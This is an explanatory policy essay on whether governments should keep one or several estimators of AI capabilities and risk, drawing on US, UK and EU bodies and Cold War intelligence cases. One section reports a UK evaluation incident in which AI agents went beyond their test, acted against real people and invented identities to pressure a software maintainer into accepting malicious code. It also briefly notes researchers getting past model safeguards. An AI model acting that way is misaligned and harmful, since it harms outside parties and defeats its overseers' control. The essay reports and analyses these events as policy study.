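# Should governments keep competing independent estimates of AI capabilities and risks?

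## What is being estimated, and who estimates it now

Advanced AI models write software, find security flaws and answer expert questions in biology, and governments want to know how capable each new model is and how much harm it could do. Some governments test models themselves, while others ask outside bodies or rely on what developers tell them. An estimator is any body that publishes or delivers a judgement of what AI systems can do or what risk they pose. The question is whether a government should keep one official estimator or several that check and contradict one another. Budget offices and intelligence services have faced versions of this question for decades. It has become a practical question for AI only recently, because governments have begun to act on such judgements and few bodies have the staff and access to make them.

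In June 2026 one such judgement led to the shutdown of two of the most advanced models in the world. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models, including foreign employees inside the United States. Public reporting summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traced the order to a warning from a US company. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards that stopped users from having the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its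 GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government had not disclosed the order itself, which left outsiders little to check its reasoning against.

### From a test score to a judgement of risk

A capability estimate is a measurement or forecast of what an AI system can do. One example is a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of graded tasks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. The Commerce Department made one in June when it concluded that foreign access to Anthropic's models endangered national security. The warning that reportedly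 prompted this conclusion was about the models' safeguards. To reach it, the department needed an estimate of what the models could do, and also some view of who would get past the safeguards and what those people would do next.

Two honest estimators can examine the same model and part company at several points on the way from score to risk.

Estimators may choose different tests. The benchmark in the order covers only cyber skills. James Sanders, one of the researchers who annotated the order for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the benchmark leaves out dangers such as biological ones. An estimator with a biology test might rank the same models in a different order. Even cyber tests may differ, because finding a flaw in code and working through a guarded network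 are different skills.

Estimators may also put different amounts of effort into testing a model. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in every ten attempts. An estimator who allows a single attempt will probably record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. (Repeated attempts at one task are rarely independent, so the real gain is usually smaller.) Neither estimator is wrong, and which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone searching code for flaws at home can keep retrying, while someone inside a guarded network may get only one try before an alarm goes off. A low score from a short test is also weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Theo Bearman, a contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,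 wrote that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because developers gave them too little time.

Estimators then combine the test result with assumptions about the world, which can greatly widen the gap between their estimates. In this invented example, two estimators accept the same test result, a 40% success rate against an undefended target, and both assume that a group of attackers tries once a year.

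| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 100 | 20 |
| Share that get past the model's safeguards | 50% | 10% |
| Success rate in the shared test | 40% | 40% |
| Share of those attacks that defenders fail to stop | 50% | 10% |
| Expected successful attacks in a year | 10 | 0.08 |

Estimator A expects ten successful attacks a year and Estimator B expects about one every twelve years. They differ by a factor of five on each of three assumptions, so their estimates differ by a factor of 125. More testing of the model's attack skills would not narrow that gap. Evidence about attackers, safeguards and defences might, though it is harder to get and varies from place to place. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS annotators, observed that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the security practices of a decade ago. An estimator thinking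 of those targets will put the last assumption closer to A's, while one thinking of large banks may put it closer to B's. A fuller calculation would also subtract the attacks that the same groups could carry out without the model, and account for the flaws it helps defenders repair.

The remaining questions are how severe a risk is and when it becomes large enough to act on. The White House's framework under the order defines the models it covers partly by their "national security risks". Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't clearly define such a risk, or the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that a covered model must also have. Officials therefore have to decide case by case whether a model's capabilities amount to such a risk. Two officials could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the framework covers a model.

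### One estimator or several

In a centralized arrangement, a government has one official estimator, whose judgement is the government's judgement. In a plural arrangement, two or more estimators with separate staff, methods and chains of command work on the same question. An office that tests for cyber risk and another that tests for biological risk don't meet this definition, because neither can catch the other's errors. Nor do two offices that run the same tests on the same data, since they can catch mistakes in execution but will share any blind spot in the tests.

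Separate offices also do little good if someone else can decide what they find. An estimator's freedom to reach and state an unwelcome conclusion depends largely on who sets its budget, who appoints and dismisses its head, whether it has access to the models, and whether it needs permission to publish.

Whoever controls an estimator's budget can shrink the estimator without interfering with its findings, or assign it work it lacks the resources to do. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as the benchmark. Michelle Nie noted in the CNAS commentary that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has new duties under the order, had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025.

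Governments can influence a testing body more directly by appointing and dismissing its head. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for its civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the centre has since had only an acting head, who also runs its parent institute. A head whose job depends on a superior's goodwill has a reason to avoid displeasing that superior, even if the office is legally independent.

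Access is different, because the company being tested often controls it. American developers hand over their models voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline. In practice, this may not be fully voluntary. Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed out that developers will consider how the government could reward or penalize them, given that Anthropic was then designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. But such pressure helps only the estimators the government chooses to apply it for, so a legislature's office or a university laboratory would still have to ask developers for access.

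Whoever has the right to publish an estimate decides who can check it. Evaluators routinely publish their results and methods even when they keep the test questions secret, so a wholly classified benchmark is, in Sanders's word, "unusual". The White House did not plan to release the framework either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so researchers and allied governments outside the process had to guess what it contained. Secrecy has a justification when a test result amounts to a list of ways to break into systems, but it also prevents a second estimator without clearance from knowing whether it disagrees with the first.

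### The official estimators at the end of 2026

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. It receives $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service noted that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every leading company. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward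 safety* (2026). It has since stopped publishing its research, and two former officials say that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Executive Order 14409 gave the lead role in cyber assessment to the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency within the Defense Department. After consulting other officials, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before giving them to other partners. The mandate covers only cyber skills and, according to Sanders, does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The resulting framework also excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Daniel Remler of CNAS questioned the choice of the NSA over CAISI, partly because having an intelligence agency in that role may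 put off allies considering American technology.

The other intelligence agencies have a less specific mandate. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of defense and energy to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service listed joint testing as one form this work could take. Congress has no testing office, but its committees issue judgements about risk. In September the House intelligence committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

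The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-funded comparable body. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, if CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of it. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside what is now the science and technology department, and renamed it in 2025. It does research, has no regulatory role, and began without legal power to compel developers to cooperate. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Joint testing saves both institutes work but makes each a weaker check on the other.

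The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or with independent experts. A scientific panel can also alert the office to a model that it thinks poses an EU-wide risk, which provides a second opinion of a kind. But the Commission also enforces the Act and can fine developers, so a risk estimate from the AI Office may be the first step in a legal case.

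### The Super Intelligence Force and its report

The newest American body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. It has four leaders and no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. On 15 October it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

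At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, listed the report's three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This is much wider than the NSA's brief. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relayed the White House's account that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) describes a council of up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, with two White House officials as co-chairs. Because the council is an advisory panel and not a laboratory, its report will presumably rely on tests that other bodies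 have run.

There was no sign of a published report by 5 December 2026. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) said that in mid-November the Force was discussing how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks. On 3 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still described the Force's 120-day assessment as work in progress.

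The United States has several estimators, but its arrangement is closer to centralized than plural. Remler called the order's division of work among economic and security agencies a "three-headed hydra" and expected friction. But friction among offices that contribute to one decision is not the same as rival estimates. On cyber capability, one official decides which models the order covers, and every office involved answers to the president. The advisers' report comes nearest to a second opinion because it overlaps with the NSA's work on cyber, but it will go to a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Rival official judgements of the same models are more likely to come from the UK or the EU.

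### Five positions

Reformers could take this arrangement in five directions, each with an institution behind it that has a record to examine.

- Build up one central agency, with enough money, staff and access to do the job properly, and let its estimate stand as the government's.
- Have rival teams inside government assess the same evidence separately, as intelligence services sometimes do, and show decision-makers where they differ.
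- Give the legislature an assessor of its own, on the model of the Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimates Congress uses when it considers bills.
- Let separate forecasters work independently but require them to agree on one number that binds both the executive and the legislature, as some US states do with revenue forecasts.
- Leave the rival estimates to companies, universities and non-profit groups outside government, and secure them access to the models.

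Outside evaluation and a central agency both have advocates in the AI debate. Bearman objected that the order's benchmarking has no apparent role for independent evaluators, and proposed access standards so that qualified outsiders could share the work. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and backing for the central agency, CAISI, and Remler thought it should at least have been a co-leader under the order, though supporting a stronger CAISI doesn't necessarily mean wanting it to be the only evaluator. The arguments for rival analysts, a legislative scorekeeper and an agreed forecast come mainly from intelligence and public budgeting. How well they apply to AI depends on how closely estimating AI risk resembles counting missiles or forecasting tax revenue.

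## The case for one central assessor

Supporters of a single assessor argue first that few people can do the work. Most people skilled at eliciting a new model's capabilities work for the companies that build such models. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that defining the models under government review too broadly would exhaust the limited talent available. His colleague Matthew Ferren suspected that the Treasury got a prominent part in Executive Order 14409 because it is one of the few departments with capacity left. Even the well-funded UK AISI has to be selective about how it uses its staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call its technical staff its most critical asset and advise the institute to stick to work where it adds something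 unique.

Splitting a small group of evaluators between two offices could produce two shallow tests instead of one thorough one, and shallow tests tend to understate what a model can do. The work also requires both technical and national security knowledge, which are seldom found together. Nguyen thinks developers lack the national security experience to tell which risks are actionable, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring security information into their tests. A government may be able to build one team with both kinds of knowledge but not a second. The supply of evaluators isn't completely fixed, though, since some researchers who would never join an intelligence agency might work for a civilian office or a legislature.

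Access is scarce too. An unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a useful test may require switching off some of its safeguards, so developers are likely to allow such tests only by a few bodies they trust. UK AISI has no legal power to compel them, and its privileged position did not guarantee access in autumn 2026. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them (relayed in Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The request was reportedly meant to secure US systems before partners got the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration then dropped it, according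 to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

The episode is weaker evidence for a single assessor than it first appears. Both companies had shared models with the British before, and the reported obstacle was a request from their own government. A government with that much influence could also use it to get a second estimator access to the models. The administration was already using its influence in other ways. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

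One reason secrecy favours a single assessor is that each additional body holding secrets adds another chance of a leak. A body that tests cyber skills may hold unreleased models and a list of unrepaired software flaws. Suppose each such body has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 5% with one body, about 14% with three and about 23% with five. But the bodies are unlikely to be equally at risk, and a single store of secrets is a more attractive target. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA, and the WannaCry attack of May 2017 used one of them to spread through hospitals and businesses.

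Supporters also want one office to be accountable for the estimate, so that a legislature knows whom to question if it turns out wrong. If four offices contribute, each can blame the others, and a minister can pick whichever estimate suits the policy. In an emergency, officials deciding within hours whether to have a model withdrawn can't wait for two laboratories to reconcile their methods.

The export dispute of June 2026 was a small example of the confusion that supporters of a central assessor fear. While the Commerce Department was treating Anthropic's models as a danger, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A shared estimate might have revealed the conflict sooner, but someone would still have had to decide which department's needs came first.

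### How Executive Order 14409 concentrates assessment

The order of 2 June 2026 is the nearest thing the United States has to this position in practice. It spreads the design of the test across several departments and then leaves the verdict to one official. Its text, which CNAS reproduced with comments, sets out these steps:

1. The Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber skills. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.
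2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
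5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but the president rejected that draft hours before a planned signing.

Only part of this is voluntary. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, told developers, "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might be given the label without seeing the assessment behind it. Vivek Chilukuri noted in the CNAS commentary that the order also doesn't settle what happens when a company and the government disagree about whether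 a model is covered.

The order allowed 60 days for this work, until 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the framework was finished on time, although the White House has kept it from the public. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside government or testing the security of classified networks.

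That ambiguity matters because the NSA is a customer as well as an assessor. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Supporters can fairly say that an agency that uses these models every day will understand them better than one that has them for 30 days. But the NSA also has an interest in which models it can use and who else gets them, and its director's decisions under the order may affect both. A central assessor with no operational mission would not have that conflict of interest.

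### Each tester is a place where a test can go wrong

Events in 2026 added an argument about the danger of testing itself. To find out how much damage a model could do, evaluators may give it tools, remove some of its safeguards and set it a hard task. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) described what happened when the British institute did this with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own.

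The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses for cyber tests. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no harm outside the tests, but acknowledged that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

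Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would recur, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents picked up accounts and material it had left behind. A faulty prompt also contributed in some runs by leading the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within bounds, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

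The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

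If an experienced and well-funded institute could misjudge this, a newer one might too, and every additional tester would have to build the same containment and keep it up to date. This is probably the best new argument for a single assessor. Still, the danger depends more on the number of risky runs and how well testers contain them than on the number of assessors. A second assessor that repeated all 122 runs would roughly double the exposure. One that reanalysed the first assessor's records would add almost none, though it would miss anything the original tests missed.

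The pause also showed a weakness of relying on one tester. For about two months, the British government went without its own institute's highest-risk cyber tests. A second tester could have continued some of them, unless its configuration had the same flaw and it had to stop too. That is quite possible, since the institute described its configuration as common practice in the field.

### Pearl Harbor and the French nuclear merger

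Supporters of central assessment can cite a precedent from American intelligence. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Army and Navy ran separate intelligence services, and no office was responsible for combining their information. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within the harbour. American codebreakers, who were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, decoded the request in October, but Washington did not pass it to the commanders in Hawaii. On the morning of the attack, an Army radar crew reported a large group of aircraft, which an officer mistook for American bombers due from the mainland.

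A congressional inquiry in 1946 recommended integrating Army and Navy intelligence. President Truman had already set up a small Central Intelligence Group, which the National Security Act of 1947 replaced with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The CIA's duties included correlating and evaluating intelligence from across the government. A similar case can be made for AI. A developer's incident report, a test result and a police file on a hacking group could each look minor to the office that holds it but alarming to someone who sees all three.

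The history supports pooling information in one place better than it supports having a single judge. The 1947 Act let the departments keep their own intelligence services and continue evaluating evidence themselves. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of the failure, found that the warnings were hard to pick out from many misleading signals, a large number of which pointed to attacks elsewhere. Officials in several offices expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia, and a single office with every document might have expected the same. The AI order itself separates pooling from judging in one area by setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

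France's nuclear regulator, the ASN, used to make decisions about reactor safety while relying on a public institute, the IRSN, for much of the technical assessment. On 1 January 2025, France merged the two into a single authority, the ASNR. The government was planning a new generation of reactors and argued that the merger would speed up reviews and pool scarce skills. Supporters of the merger could point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long kept technical experts and regulatory decisions in one agency.

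IRSN staff went on strike over the plan in February 2023, and the National Assembly rejected a first attempt the following month. Opponents feared that experts would soften their findings once they shared an employer with the people making the decisions. They also valued the institute's published opinions, which let outsiders see where the regulator had departed from its experts' advice. Some warned that a reorganization would drive away specialists just as the workload was growing. Parliament passed the merger in 2024 and required the new authority's internal rules to distinguish the staff who assess a case from those who prepare the decision.

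Less than two years of operation is too short a time to judge the effect on safety. One French body mostly advised and the other decided, so they weren't rival estimators. The case is more relevant to whether the office that assesses an AI model should also decide what to do about it. UK AISI has no regulatory role, so its researchers don't face the difficulty of doing both. The NSA's director does, at least in part, because the director helps design the benchmark and then applies the label.

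### What a second estimator would cost

Supporters often present duplication as a waste of money. The sums involved are small by the standards of national governments.

| Body | Approximate annual budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Testing models, guidance and standards |
| UK AISI | $80 million | Testing models and safety research |
| Congressional Budget Office | $70 million (fiscal 2025) | Budget forecasts and cost estimates for bills |

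A second American estimator on CAISI's scale would cost about $10 million a year, and one on the British scale about $80 million. An estimator that mainly analysed other people's data would be comparable to the Congressional Budget Office, which spends most of its budget on a staff of roughly 270. One that ran its own tests would also need computing power and secure facilities. If, to use an invented figure, a mistaken judgement about a major model cost the economy $1 billion, an estimator costing $80 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one such mistake about every twelve years.

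Cost is a stronger argument against splitting a small budget between two bodies than against funding a second body with new money. If a skilled evaluator costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 25 people and no computing. Splitting them between two offices would leave neither able to cover cyber and biological risks properly. Raising CAISI's budget to the British level would take another $70 million a year, and a government with only that much to spend might reasonably do so before founding a rival.

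A second estimator would also burden developers. If two estimators took turns within the order's 30-day window, each would have 15 days, and outside evaluators already complain of too little time. If they worked at once, the developer would have to support two teams and protect its model in two places. A shared secure facility could reduce that burden without merging the teams, but a fault in the facility would affect both. On these figures, money is a weak reason to have only one estimator, and the shortage of people and testing time is a stronger one.

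### Who would catch the assessor's mistakes

The main objection to a single assessor is that nobody else is in a position to notice its mistakes. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) raised a version of this objection to the NSA's role. She accepted that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outside researchers can't learn where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently. This undercuts the claim that a single body is easier to hold to account, because Congress may know whom to blame but lack the evidence to tell whether blame is due.

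Defenders reply that an agency can build review into its own work. It could have a separate team repeat a sample of tests, appoint a panel of cleared outsiders, or protect staff who record a dissent. It could also bring in a rival team for a single question, as the CIA did with the Team B exercise of 1976. Such reviewers would share the agency's access, so developers would not have to open their models to anyone new.

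The British incident is some evidence of how well this works. UK AISI's security team, which was not running the evaluation, noticed the agents' behaviour when its general monitoring picked up the traffic. The institute then published an account of its failings and said it intended to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, conduct an independent review. But internal checks had missed the assumption behind the incident, which was that open internet access was an acceptable risk. The institute had made that judgement with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved.

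Internal reviewers will probably catch a faulty prompt or a miscounted result. It is harder for them to challenge an assumption that the whole agency shares, especially if their careers depend on the person who approved it. A legislature could protect reviewers by giving them fixed terms, their own budget and the right to report to it directly. Executive Order 14409 provides none of these protections. A reviewer who had all of them, along with the means to run separate tests, would be close to a second estimator.

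## The case for rival estimates inside government

Supporters of rival offices want the second opinion to come from a separate agency with its own chief. The political scientist Martin Landau made the basic argument for overlap between offices in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), at a time when administrative reformers treated it as waste. He pointed out that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, and that an airliner is reliable because so much of it is redundant. If a part fails one time in ten, and a backup fails independently at the same rate, both will fail together only one time in a hundred. A third cuts that to one in a thousand. As long as the parts don't fail for the same reason, adding more reduces the chance of failure much faster than it raises the cost.

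When two offices disagree about a danger, officials must decide which to believe. A second office is therefore not a simple backup, like a second set of brakes that stops a car when the first fails. Suppose each office independently misses a real danger one time in ten and raises a false alarm one time in ten. Officials who act whenever either office raises an alarm will miss only 1% of dangers, but they will also act in 19% of cases where there is no danger. If they wait for both offices to agree, they will miss 19% of dangers and act in only 1% of cases where there is none. With a second office, officials must choose which kind of error to reduce and accept more of the other.

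Alexander George, another political scientist, argued in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) that agencies will fight over policy anyway, so a president who wants to benefit from the fight should make it fair. He set three conditions. No participant should be much weaker than the others in information, expertise, analytical staff, influence or bargaining skill. The president, or someone acting for the president, has to supervise. And there must be enough time for a proper debate. George wanted a neutral "custodian" to strengthen the weaker side and watch for warning signs, such as a plan whose assumptions only its supporters had checked. The CIA, for example, both planned the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and judged its chances. George was mainly concerned with choices between policies, but rival estimates need much the same protection.

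Richard Betts doubted that any such design would prevent failure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that the leaders who received the analysis usually made the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures. Giving every side a well-resourced advocate may only make the uncertainty more obvious, and a leader facing several respectable opinions can pick the most convenient. Betts saw problems with the other standard remedies too. Planning for the worst case is expensive and produces false alarms until people stop listening, and an official devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual. He still thought reforms could help at the margin. Three American cases, in which later evidence largely settled who was right, give some idea of how much they can help.

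### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have up to ten prototype ICBMs in service by mid-1959, and 500 within another two or three years. By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree, and their joint estimate gave three forecasts for mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200 missiles, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50.

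The true number was about four. The Air Force forecast was roughly 50 times too high, the CIA's nearly 40 times and the Army and Navy's more than 12 times. The Army and Navy had better reasons for caution, since nobody had found the launch sites that a large force would need. They also had an interest in a low estimate, because it weakened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget. Rivalry extended the range of estimates towards the true number, but not nearly far enough, because all the forecasters were estimating what Soviet factories could produce without having seen what the Soviet Union had deployed.

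Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. American Corona satellites began returning film in August 1960, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the supposed missile gap had helped John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. Senators and columnists had made the high forecasts public, while the estimate containing the lower forecasts was secret.

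### Team B, 1976

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing estimate in 1975. Some members thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet nuclear forces, and they had a point, since US intelligence agencies had underpredicted for much of the 1960s how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

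Team A consisted of the government analysts who wrote the regular estimate. Three outside panels covered air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic aims, and only the last is generally remembered as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. His team acknowledged in its report that its members had been chosen because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team accused the agencies of counting weapons while ignoring Soviet doctrine, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

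Team B's checkable claims held up poorly. It thought that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it treated the aircraft as able to strike the United States. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote the main history of the exercise, put the actual number at 235. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 did not count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, though American agencies went on arguing about its range. Team B also suggested that the Soviet Union might have secretly deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, although the team had found no evidence of one and none later came to light.

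The claims about Soviet aims are harder to judge. Soviet planners did prepare to fight a nuclear war, but that doesn't show that their leaders expected to win one. The agencies' regular analysts also made mistakes. A 1989 CIA review found that their forecasts from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had overestimated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernization. Team B had pushed them toward even higher estimates.

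The contest was also lopsided, because several of Team B's members and advisers were prominent and experienced in policy fights, while many of the analysts they faced were much younger. Accounts of the exercise reached the press by the end of 1976, and opponents of arms control used its conclusions to support their case. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the exercise had some merit but that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion.

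### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, senators about to vote on war asked for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, and US intelligence agencies produced one in about three weeks. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

One of the main pieces of evidence for the judgement that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme was its attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had its own centrifuge specialists. They thought the tubes were too narrow and too thick-walled to be a sensible choice, and noted that they matched the size and alloy of a rocket that Iraq already made. The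 State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) had no such specialists, but it accepted their analysis. Unlike the Energy Department, it also dissented from the overall judgement, because it did not find the evidence compelling.

| Question | CIA and most agencies | Energy Department | INR | What inspectors found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What were the tubes for? | Centrifuges | Probably rockets | Probably rockets | Rockets |
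| Had Iraq restarted its nuclear programme? | Yes | Yes | Evidence inadequate | No |
| Did Iraq have chemical and biological weapons? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No stockpiles |

INR did best, although on the last question it was as wrong as everyone else. It changed little, partly because its strongest ally, the Energy Department, agreed with it only in part. The department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed, on weaker grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, which left INR alone on the most important question. An analyst later told a presidential commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war.

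Few readers saw the argument in full. The public version, released on 4 October, mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the Energy Department or INR and left out INR's main dissent. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the classified version's short summary. The president's one-page summary mentioned the dispute over the tubes. Ten days after the estimate was completed, the Senate authorized war by 77 votes to 23. Bob Graham, who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had read the classified version and later wrote that the dissents had contributed to his vote against.

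### When rivalry helped

The Energy Department could challenge the CIA on the tubes because it employed people who knew how centrifuges worked. INR shows that a small office can do well by recognizing someone else's expertise, but only if that expertise exists outside the agency it is checking. Technical staff can still be wrong, as Army specialists in conventional weapons were when they told the CIA that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets.

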